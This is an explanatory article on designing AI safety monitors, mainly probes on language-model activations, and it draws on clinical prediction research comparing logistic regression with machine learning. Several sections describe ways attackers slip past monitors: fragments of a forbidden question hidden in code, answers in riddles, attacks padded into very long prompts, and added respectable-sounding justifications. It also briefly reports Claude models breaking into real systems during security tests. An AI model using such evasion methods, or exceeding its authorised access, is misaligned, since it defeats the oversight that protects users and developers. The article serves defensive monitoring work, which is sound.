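# Choosing Between Interpretable and Flexible Models for AI Safety Monitors

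## What a safety monitor does and how it is judged

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads what goes into, through or out of an AI system and flags what may be harmful. Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. A monitor adds a separate check that can still work when that training fails.

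Monitors range in size from logistic regressions, which add up weighted numbers and turn the sum into a probability, to language models that read a conversation and reason about it. Large monitors can capture more complicated patterns but cost more to run. Small ones are thought to be easier to understand and to give more trustworthy probabilities, but those claims need checking. Anyone who builds a monitor therefore has to decide when a simple model is good enough and how to tell.

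### When a monitor acts and what follows a flag

A monitor computes a score for a piece of text, or for an action that an AI system is about to take, and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. It can run at several points. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that score a user's request for signs of a planned cyberattack before Gemini answers. A request often includes more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a flag that the user's own words would not.

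Other monitors keep reading while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why a monitor needs to see both the prompt and the reply. An attacker can scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and ask the model to join them, so that only the reply reveals the attack. An attacker can also ask for the answer in riddles that look innocent to anyone who has not seen the question. The paper's monitor reads the prompt first and then the reply in small batches, always with the prompt in view. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 attempts, against 13 over 695,000 for an older system with separate monitors for prompts and replies. That is about half the rate, though the comparison is uncertain because testers found only two weaknesses in the newer system.

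A monitor can also review stored transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that such a monitor can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for it, so it can use more computation. The drawback is that it can't stop an action that has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The company has since built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

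A flag can lead to actions other than refusal. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back a reply while further checks run, and blocking users after serious violations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can hand a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the milder option of adding instructions to steer the reply.

What happens after a flag matters for the choice of model, because a monitor whose flags only trigger a second look can be allowed many more mistakes than one whose flags end the conversation. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first monitor that used little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to one that used more, and the two together refused 0.05%, so about 110 exchanges got a second look for every refusal. Human reviewers at the end of the chain also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had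 wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

### From text to a probability

A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which it uses to predict what comes next. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each token has 4,096 activations at every layer (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The individual numbers aren't labeled, but together they carry much of what the model has extracted from the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It takes very little extra compute to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

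The standard simple probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant and s the score. Suppose that there were only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 2, 1 and 1.5 and a constant of −1. The score would be 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. A second formula squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

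p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Each extra point multiplies the odds of harm by e, about 2.7. Training finds the weights and constant that give high probabilities to examples labelled harmful and low ones to examples labelled harmless, with a penalty that grows steeply as mistakes become more confident. Since a text has many tokens, the builder also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the mean.

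### What flexibility buys

Logistic regression separates "harmful" from "harmless" with one flat boundary through the space of activations, so it cannot fit some patterns that a model with a bending boundary can. Suppose two activations are each either 0 or 1, and a text is harmful when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and intercept b, the two harmful combinations have scores w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the two harmless ones have scores b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no choice of weights can put both harmful scores above both harmless ones.

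Adding parameters to a probe makes it more flexible, and so does having it use more of the activations at once. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, treats these two changes separately. One of its probes is a small neural network with a middle layer of 256 units. With 4,096 activations as input, such a network has over a million weights, while logistic regression has 4,096. Monitors such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI released for classifying text by reasoning about a written policy, are far more flexible than any probe. OpenAI says this approach depends less on the details of past training, but that the gain only sometimes justifies the added cost and delay.

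A monitor may not need the extra flexibility. The language model has already applied dozens of layers of curved functions to the text, and if these have separated harmful requests from harmless ones, a flat boundary may be enough. Flexibility also makes overfitting more likely, where a model fits the accidents of its training sample and then does worse on new cases.

Logistic regression can overfit when trained on activations, though people often assume it won't. Tsatsos trains probes on 450 prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B each probe has 4,096 weights. With more weights than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random. Regularisation, a training penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, protects such a probe from overfitting. People can also overestimate how much flexible probes overfit. Kramár and colleagues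 ran their probes, including the flexible ones, through the training data 1,000 times and saw little or no overfitting on held-out data.

### Counting errors

Two rates describe a monitor's mistakes at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the remainder, the share it misses, is the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

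Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because a single miss could be catastrophic. A narrower classifier has since cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The announcement gives no detection rate for either version, so it is hard to judge how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

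The false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, a linear probe that averages over all tokens, flagged 1.05% of ordinary coding prompts and, at the same threshold, 11.41% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful cases in the traffic it sees. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Although both rates sound respectable, the monitor would be unusable if every flag led to a refusal or a banned account.

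To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means that every harmful case scores above every harmless one, and guessing would achieve 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the monitor in the last paragraph would have the same AUROC if half its traffic were harmful. This is convenient for research, but it makes the AUROC a poor guide to how many of a monitor's flags will be right.

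These figures hold only for data similar to the data used to produce them. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can make a monitor that did well in testing fail. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.69% of short attack prompts. When the researchers placed attacks in very long prompts padded with software code, it missed 99.13%, because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. Attackers also create shifts by inventing new methods, so *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) treats attack types absent from training as normal for a deployed monitor.

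### Ranking well and giving the right probabilities

A monitor is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often cases turn out to be harmful. For example, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 should be harmful. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An example with ten invented cases and two invented monitors shows the difference.

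| Case | In truth | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Both monitors score every harmful case above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But monitor A's probabilities add up to 9.38, which implies about nine harmful cases when there are three. Monitor B's add up to 3.00. Ten cases are far too few to establish that B is well calibrated, but they are enough to rule out that A is. If A's probabilities were correct and the cases were independent, the chance of cases 4 to 10 all being harmless would be about 1 in 60 million.

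This hardly matters if the builder only wants flags and has labelled data for placing the threshold. With a threshold of 0.96, monitor A makes no mistakes. It matters when someone takes the monitor's 0.95 at face value, for instance to decide whether a reviewer should spend an hour on a case. The reverse failure is also possible. If a monitor gave each of the ten cases a probability of 0.3, the average would be right, but its scores would not distinguish one case from another.

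The word "calibrated" can be confusing. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that they set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. This sets how often a monitor fires but doesn't show whether its probabilities are right.

### Simple, readable, calibrated

Discussions of simple models often fail to distinguish three properties. The first is simplicity of form, which means that the score is a weighted sum. Such a sum can still have many terms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer, which has about 188,000 weights.

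A monitor is readable if a person can inspect it and see why it flagged a case. Whether a weighted sum is readable depends on its inputs. Tsatsos compares his probes with logistic regressions on word counts, which have one weight per word, so anyone can look up how much "kill" adds to the score. The probes apply the same formula to activations, and a person can't tell why a case was flagged just from seeing a large weight on the 2,017th number. A flexible monitor that writes out its reasoning may look more readable than either, but showing that the written reasons produced the verdict takes further evidence.

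A simple, readable model is not necessarily well calibrated. Doubling all the weights and the constant of a logistic regression changes a predicted probability of 0.88 to 0.98, but the model stays as simple and readable as before and ranks every case the same way. There is some basis for the belief that simple models are well calibrated, because in the usual set-up, fitting the constant makes the average predicted probability on the training data equal the share of harmful examples there. That share is 44% in the 450 prompts that Tsatsos uses. Nothing in the fitting keeps the average right on live traffic, where perhaps one request in ten thousand is harmful.

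## What clinical prediction research found about simple and flexible models

Medical researchers also have to choose between simple and flexible models. A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Logistic regression is the standard method, and many research groups have tried to beat it with more flexible methods. Their results are useful prior evidence for anyone building a monitor, although the differences between patient records and activations limit the comparison.

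### The 2019 review

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) searched for medical studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict the same yes-or-no outcome. They found 71, most of them small, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The machine learning methods included decision trees (which sort patients with a series of yes-or-no questions), random forests (which average many such trees) and neural networks.

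The review extracted 282 comparisons of AUROC and checked each for five signs of bias. The most common was a faulty or unclear validation procedure. The other four concerned unequal treatment of the two models, such as giving them different predictors. A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if the reviewers could rule out all five.

Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 low-risk comparisons, but it had a clear one in the 137 high-risk comparisons. The review measures differences on the scale ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). The average difference in the low-risk group was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.80, this interval corresponds to an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83 for the flexible model. The average difference in the high-risk group was 0.34, which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. Someone who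 pooled all the comparisons without checking their quality would have concluded that machine learning was better.

In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or potentially biased, often because researchers had chosen variables or settings using all the data, including the part meant for testing. Someone building a probe can easily make the same mistake. Suppose probes on 30 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and the builder tests each of them on the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Chance moves each result by about 0.04 in either direction, so the best of the 30 will usually score several hundredths above 0.85. Flexible models tend to have more settings to try, so this error probably inflates their results more.

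The review leaves open the possibility that flexible methods sometimes help. Single decision trees, which appeared in 30 studies, did worse than the other machine learning methods and pulled the average down. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used only one hidden layer. Most studies also used a basic form of logistic regression, and only seven looked for curved relationships between a predictor and the outcome. Bias may not explain the whole gap between the high-risk and low-risk comparisons, because they may also have differed in other ways, such as sample size.

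The result covers only AUROC, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants trustworthy probabilities. Of the 71 studies, 56 (79%) did not mention calibration, and only one assessed clinical utility, meaning whether acting on the model's predictions would do more good than harm. The review therefore does not support the belief that logistic regression is better calibrated than the alternatives. Reporting does not seem to have improved soon afterwards. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined 62 cancer studies published in 2019 and found that 11 reported calibration.

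### Larger and newer comparisons

Flexible models look better when there is much more data. In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) compared four methods on 16 public data sets, each with 70,000 to 1,000,000 records. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, had the best or joint best AUROC on 14 of them. A random forest had the best AUROC on the other two. Logistic regression's AUROC was on average 0.028 lower than XGBoost's.

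That average probably overstates the gap on real patients. Eight of the 16 data sets are synthetic, generated from smaller real ones. Seven have exactly a million records, which suggests they are among the synthetic ones, and their average gap is 0.037. The average gap in the other nine is 0.021, and it falls to 0.012 without one data set on breast tumours. On the other hand, Silvey and Liu left the flexible methods at their default settings, and tuning might have improved them. Their logistic regression was also basic, with no penalty and no terms for interactions between predictors.

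In studies with smaller samples, the newer results are much like those of 2019. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will gain little from having a blocked artery reopened. The regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review still describes machine learning as generally equal or superior, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. It suggests that small samples and overfitting explain the weakest results, but they could also explain some of the best ones. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression had the highest AUROC of the main models, again by a small margin.

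### Why medical records suit logistic regression

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that no method is best everywhere and that clinical tables happen to have properties that favour regression. Researchers usually have a small set of predictors they already know are relevant, and most of these have a roughly linear relationship with the outcome, so a flexible model has few nonlinear relationships or interactions to find.

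Medical data are also noisy. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes because records omit much of what affects recovery and some entries are wrong or missing. No model can predict this variation, and flexible models overfit to it more easily.

Noise does less harm when the model has more data to average it out. Researchers often express the amount of data as events per variable, the number of patients in the rarer outcome group divided by the number of predictors. A study with 200 deaths among 2,000 patients and 20 predictors has 10 events per variable, a traditional minimum for logistic regression.

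van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, tested how much more the flexible methods need. They took records from three groups of patients with head injuries or head and neck cancer, copied them to create larger data sets, and had each of five methods in turn generate artificial outcomes. Each method therefore had a version of the data in which it was the right model. The researchers then trained every method on samples of increasing size and measured optimism, the amount by which its AUROC on the training data exceeded its AUROC on held-out data.

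Logistic regression generally reached a stable AUROC with low optimism at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were often still unstable, with too much optimism, at more than 200 events per variable. But regression's AUROC levelled off at a lower value when the true pattern was complicated. In the cancer data with outcomes generated by a random forest, it levelled off at 0.88, while a random forest reached 0.93. The random split favoured the forest somewhat, because it put copies of the same patients into both the training and the test data.

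Silvey and Liu similarly used their 16 data sets to estimate how many records each method needed to come within 0.02 of the AUROC it achieved on the full data.

| Method | Mean AUROC on full data | Median records needed | Mean events per variable needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.790 | 696 | 11 |
| Random forest | 0.815 | 3,404 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 0.818 | 9,960 | 205 |
| Neural network | 0.808 | 12,298 | 342 |

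The neural network needed the most data, even though it had only one hidden layer of 20 units. XGBoost can be worth using with fewer than 10,000 records. The table shows when each method gets close to its own best result, and a method whose best result is higher can overtake logistic regression well before that point. On the breast tumour data, XGBoost needed 19,668 records to reach about 0.76, but logistic regression reached only 0.68 with all 116,640. Silvey and Liu also cite studies in which tuned tree methods did better than regression with fewer than 5,000 patients.

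Researchers have often given flexible methods less data per predictor than regression. In the cancer studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed, the median was 8 events per predictor for regression models, 3.4 for other single methods such as neural networks, and 1.7 for ensembles, which combine several models. The two experiments suggest that flexible methods need far more. Researchers may use so little data partly because they lack guidance. According to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, sample size calculations are well established for traditional statistical methods but not for machine learning.

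### Predictions that depend on the sample

A model can have a respectable AUROC and still give a patient a probability that depends largely on who happened to be in the training data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 research teams that each trained a logistic regression on a different sample of 100 people from the same population. The estimates for one person with a true risk of about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 people in each sample, the estimates for such a person still varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

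A real team has only one sample, so Riley and Collins recommend a check based on bootstrapping. The team draws a new sample of the same size from its own data, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It then repeats every step of building the model, including any tuning, and uses the new model to predict each original patient's risk. After at least 200 repetitions, the team can see how much each patient's estimate varies.

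They tried this on records of 40,830 people who had had heart attacks, using seven predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. A logistic regression's predictions changed by 0.0027 on average with all the data, and by 0.03 with a random subset of 300 patients, of whom 21 died. Some people's predictions changed much more than the average. For example, a patient whose original estimate was 0.5 could get anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

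Flexible models can be less stable than simple ones, but this depends heavily on their settings. In Riley and Collins's sample of 752 patients, the predictions of a random forest with default settings moved by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.019 for a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. When they limited each tree to a depth of three questions, the forest's average also fell to 0.019.

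The AUROC is a poor indicator of this instability. Across the bootstrap versions of that LASSO model, it stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79, while patients with an original estimate of 0.4 got new estimates from about 0.2 to 0.6. If a monitor were this unstable, whether it flagged a borderline conversation would depend partly on which examples happened to be in the training set. The bootstrap check is practical for a probe, because fitting a logistic regression 200 times takes little computation once the activations are stored. It would take far more computation for a fine-tuned language model.

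### From patient records to activations

The medical evidence doesn't show that a linear probe will do as well as a more flexible monitor, because a probe has thousands of inputs and most of the clinical models had far fewer. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies that used high-dimensional data, images or signals. Only seven of the studies they included had more than 100 predictors. In those seven, the differences between simple and flexible models were close to zero, but all 23 comparisons were at high risk of bias.

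Counting a probe's inputs exaggerates how flexible it is, because activations often carry overlapping information and a penalty on the weights limits how far the probe can use each one. Tsatsos's training set has about 200 harmful prompts for 4,096 activations, or 0.05 events per variable. The traditional medical minimum of 10 would require more than 40,000 harmful prompts, but it was designed for regressions on a handful of measurements, usually without such a penalty.

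A penalty does not guarantee stable predictions, though. Riley and Collins also added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real predictors of their 752 heart patients. Predictions from an ordinary logistic regression then moved by 0.038 on average. LASSO reduced this only to 0.029, because it repeatedly selected some of the random columns and dropped some of the real predictors.

It is also disputed whether a linear probe belongs with the statistical models or the machine learning models in the medical comparison. Hu and colleagues distinguish statistical logistic regression, in which researchers fix the predictors and settings in advance using what they know about the disease, from a machine learning version that tunes its penalty on the data and may select its predictors automatically. By this definition, a linear probe is machine learning, because its builder usually tries several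 penalties and layers and keeps what works best, and nobody picks individual activations on theoretical grounds.

Hu and colleagues attribute their definition to the 2019 review, but the review used a different one. It counted logistic regression with a tuned penalty as regression, and 41 of its 71 studies used the data to select variables before fitting any model. So the review did not compare predictors picked by experts with patterns found by machines, and it would have counted a probe as regression if it had covered activations. The label matters less than where the inputs come from. Clinical models use measurements such as age, whereas a probe's inputs come from a large neural network that has already done the flexible modeling.

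The argument from noise is also weaker for monitors. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning does best where the signal is strong relative to the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and Hu and colleagues consider it clearly superior for classifying images and text. Nobody can tell from a heart patient's record whether the patient will die within 30 days, but a careful reader can often tell from a conversation whether someone is asking for help with a cyberattack. Labels for harm are still noisy, because reasonable people disagree about borderline requests. But the highest achievable accuracy is probably greater than in most of medicine, so a flexible model has more room to improve on a simple one.

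The medical results therefore can't show whether a linear probe will beat a small neural network on the same activations, or whether either will match a language model that reads the text. They are more useful for deciding how to run the comparison. An apparent advantage for a flexible model is doubtful until both models have been given the same inputs, tuned with equal effort and tested on data that neither model's builder has used for any decision.

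### What medical standards ask of a new model

Poor reporting made many of these studies hard to judge, so medical researchers wrote a checklist. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. The researchers chose the items through two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 respondents, and a final meeting. The checklist doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model. For judging whether a study is sound, Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, and its successor PROBAST+AI, which was then still in preparation. PROBAST+AI assesses a prediction model's quality and risk of bias, so a paper could report every item on the checklist and still fail that assessment.

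Several items in the TRIPOD+AI checklist apply to monitors without change, including the one on defining the outcome clearly. Researchers should report how and when they assessed the outcome and, if this took judgement, who made the judgement and whether they were kept from seeing information that could sway them. For a monitor, the outcome is harm, which nearly always takes judgement to assess. A developer should therefore publish the rule that separates harmful from harmless cases, and say whether people or a language model applied it and whether they could see the monitor's score. Without this information, a detection rate of 90% has no definite meaning, because a stricter or looser rule could change it.

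The checklist also asks how researchers divided their data, and its glossary says that no participant should appear in both the training and the evaluation data. Otherwise, a model can score well by recognising cases it has already seen, which was also the problem with the copied patients in van der Ploeg and colleagues' experiment. For monitors, the closest equivalent of a participant is often a family of prompts, so 50 rewordings of one jailbreak should all be on the same side of the split.

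Monitor builders often train on a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic contains, as Tsatsos did. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers who change the balance of outcomes should explain why and report how they then corrected the model's probabilities. Christodoulou and colleagues call the distorted probabilities that result from rebalancing unacceptable for clinical use. The same correction matters for any monitor whose probabilities are used to make decisions.

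Comparing a new model with a simple one is good practice, but TRIPOD+AI does not require it. The checklist calls for references to existing models and, if researchers compared models, the measures they used. Hu and colleagues observe that medical studies of machine learning typically use logistic regression as the benchmark. The best argument for this practice is the 2019 review, which found that the advantage of flexible models disappeared when the comparison was fair. For a new monitor, the benchmark would normally be a linear probe, or a text-only classifier if researchers want to know whether activations add anything.

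TRIPOD+AI also encourages calibration checks without requiring them. It defines calibration in the glossary, recommends a plot of predicted against observed outcomes, and mentions calibration as an example of a performance measure to report. But researchers can satisfy the reporting item by specifying which measures they used and why, so a study could report only AUROC, give a reason, and still comply. Anyone who plans to rely on a monitor's probabilities should also ask for the calibration plot, on data with a realistic share of harmful cases, whether the monitor is a logistic regression or a language model.

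## The models to choose from

A monitor can be more flexible than logistic regression in two ways, and some monitors are flexible in only one. A monitor can draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless tokens, instead of scoring each token with a weighted sum of its activations. This helps when harm depends on a combination of activations. It can also learn how much each token should count towards the score of the whole text, instead of following a fixed rule such as taking the mean. This helps when a few tokens in a long text matter more than the rest.

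### Classifiers that use only words

The simplest candidate doesn't need a language model. A text-only classifier applies logistic regression to word counts:

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

Here c₁ is how often the first word in the vocabulary occurs and w₁ is its weight. Running the classifier takes about one addition per word of text. Word order makes no difference, so "the guard shot the thief" and "the thief shot the guard" get the same score.

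Such a classifier can still do well if the harmful and harmless examples in a data set use different words, so its success is a reason to suspect the data set. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built monitors for conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training examples, but its first attempts relied too much on particular words to show how much was at stake. The researchers changed the instructions, then used a text-only classifier to find and remove examples whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

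### Linear probes and rules for combining tokens

A linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's list of activations. The language model has already mixed information from earlier tokens into those activations, so the score can reflect context as well as the word itself. The usual way to score a whole text is to take the mean over its n tokens:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n + b

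Averaging the activations first and applying the weights once gives the same result, so this probe needs little more than addition as the text is processed. But a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average over a long text, so researchers have tried several other fixed rules.

One is to average the scores in every window of T adjacent tokens and take the highest of these averages. McKenzie and colleagues use windows of 40 tokens. Another is a moving average, which the monitor updates with each token:

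Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁

The text's score is the highest value that E reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a token's influence halves with each token that follows. Softmax aggregation instead takes a weighted average over all the tokens, weighting token j in proportion to e^(sⱼ/φ). The result approaches the mean as φ grows and the maximum as φ nears zero.

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 score +5 and 990 score −1, and b is 0. The mean is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, barely above the −1 that an entirely harmless text would get. The other rules give different scores, and some depend on whether the ten tokens are next to each other.

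| Rule | Ten tokens side by side | Ten tokens far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Highest mean over 40 tokens | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| Highest mean over 10 tokens | 5.00 | −0.40 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Highest single token | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Averages over windows work well if the evidence of harm comes in one passage about as long as the window. They also protect against stray high scores, because a single high-scoring token among harmless ones raises the average of a ten-token window only to −0.40. A moving average with α = 0.5 offers much less protection, since the same token raises it to 2.00. The softmax result depends on the scale of the scores. McKenzie and colleagues chose φ = 5 for their probe, but with φ = 1 the text in the example would score 3.82.

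Cunningham and colleagues average scores over windows of 16 tokens during training, so that one spurious token can't make a whole text look harmful. When the monitor runs, they replace the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues' monitor has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes training harder because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. If every token inherits its conversation's label, the opening is labeled harmful once and harmless once, and training pushes its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training penalty at each position in proportion to e^s, where s is the averaged score there. Positions with low scores then add little to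 the penalty, so the probe can give the opening a low score, but a confident false alarm is still penalized heavily. This changes only how the probe is trained, and the probe remains linear.

### Why maxima cause more false alarms in long texts

Adding text to a document can lower its mean score but never its maximum. A harmless document therefore has more chances to trigger a false alarm the longer it gets. Suppose that each separate ten-token window of harmless text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. A text of 1,000 tokens has 100 such windows, so the monitor flags about 0.1% of harmless texts of that length. A text of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 windows, and the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

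1 − (1 − 0.00001)^90,000 ≈ 59%

The calculation treats the windows as independent. In real documents one alarming passage often comes with others, which slows the growth.

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on harmless coding requests padded with software code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe that takes the highest moving average flagged 1.01% of the short requests and 13.55% of the long ones. The averaging probe's false positive rate fell from 1.05% to 0.5%, but that probe also missed nearly all attacks hidden in long prompts. The researchers had set the thresholds without using any long prompts. A higher threshold would reduce the moving-average probe's false alarms but make it miss more attacks.

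A monitor that interrupts a reply as soon as its score exceeds the threshold also in effect takes a maximum, whichever rule it uses to combine tokens, because it compares even a running mean with the threshold again after every token.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two lists of weights, v and q:

s = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ) + b

aⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

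The product v·xⱼ measures how harmful token j looks, and aⱼ is the token's share of the total weight. In this basic form, which McKenzie and colleagues use, the probe learns how to combine tokens but has no curved boundary. It has only twice as many weights as a linear probe on the same layer.

A learnt rule can also go wrong. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the probe scored the word "jammer" as high-stakes but gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the whole text as low-stakes. An attacker might exploit this by adding a respectable-sounding justification.

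It may seem that the probe has to recalculate every share whenever a token arrives, because the new token changes the total. Kramár and colleagues show that it only needs to store two numbers, the current weighted average A and the total weight Z. For a new token x with weight e^(q·x), the update is

Z_new = Z + e^(q·x)

A_new = A + (e^(q·x) / Z_new) × (v·x − A)

The cost per token therefore stays the same however long the text becomes.

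Attention probes can still miss a short passage in a very long text. For ten tokens to carry half the total weight in a text of 1,000, each needs 99 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its q·x must be about 4.6 higher. In a text of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 90,000 times the weight, and q·x must be about 11.4 higher. Training only on short texts does little to produce such a large gap, which would explain why the basic attention design in Kramár and colleagues' tests missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

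Training on long texts solved most of this problem but cost 22 times as much. With 4,096 activations per token and two bytes per activation, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The researchers could not fit all their long training examples in their processors' memory at once.

They therefore also looked for designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. These designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which adds a curved boundary, and then use several heads, each with its own weights. In the MultiMax design, each head takes its single highest token score, and the probe adds up the results:

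s = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + … + b

Here yⱼ is the network's output for token j. MultiMax is prone to the false alarms that come with taking maxima. A version with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of short coding requests and 82.14% of long harmless ones. A design less prone to this computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Its false positive rate rose only from 0.7% on short inputs to 1.23% on long ones, perhaps because harmless text seldom scores high for ten tokens in a row.

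Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the highest-scoring versions. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The best design records the highest and lowest values of each learnt feature across the text, so it can use the strongest evidence in either direction.

The same idea can apply to layers. McKenzie and colleagues had to test layers to choose one, and used layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) avoids this choice by combining the tokens within each layer and then combining the layers. Its smaller version has about 100,000 parameters and gives each token a weight proportional to e^tanh(w·x). Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In the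 example of 1,000 tokens, the ten harmful ones could get at most 7% of the total weight, too little to bring the score above zero.

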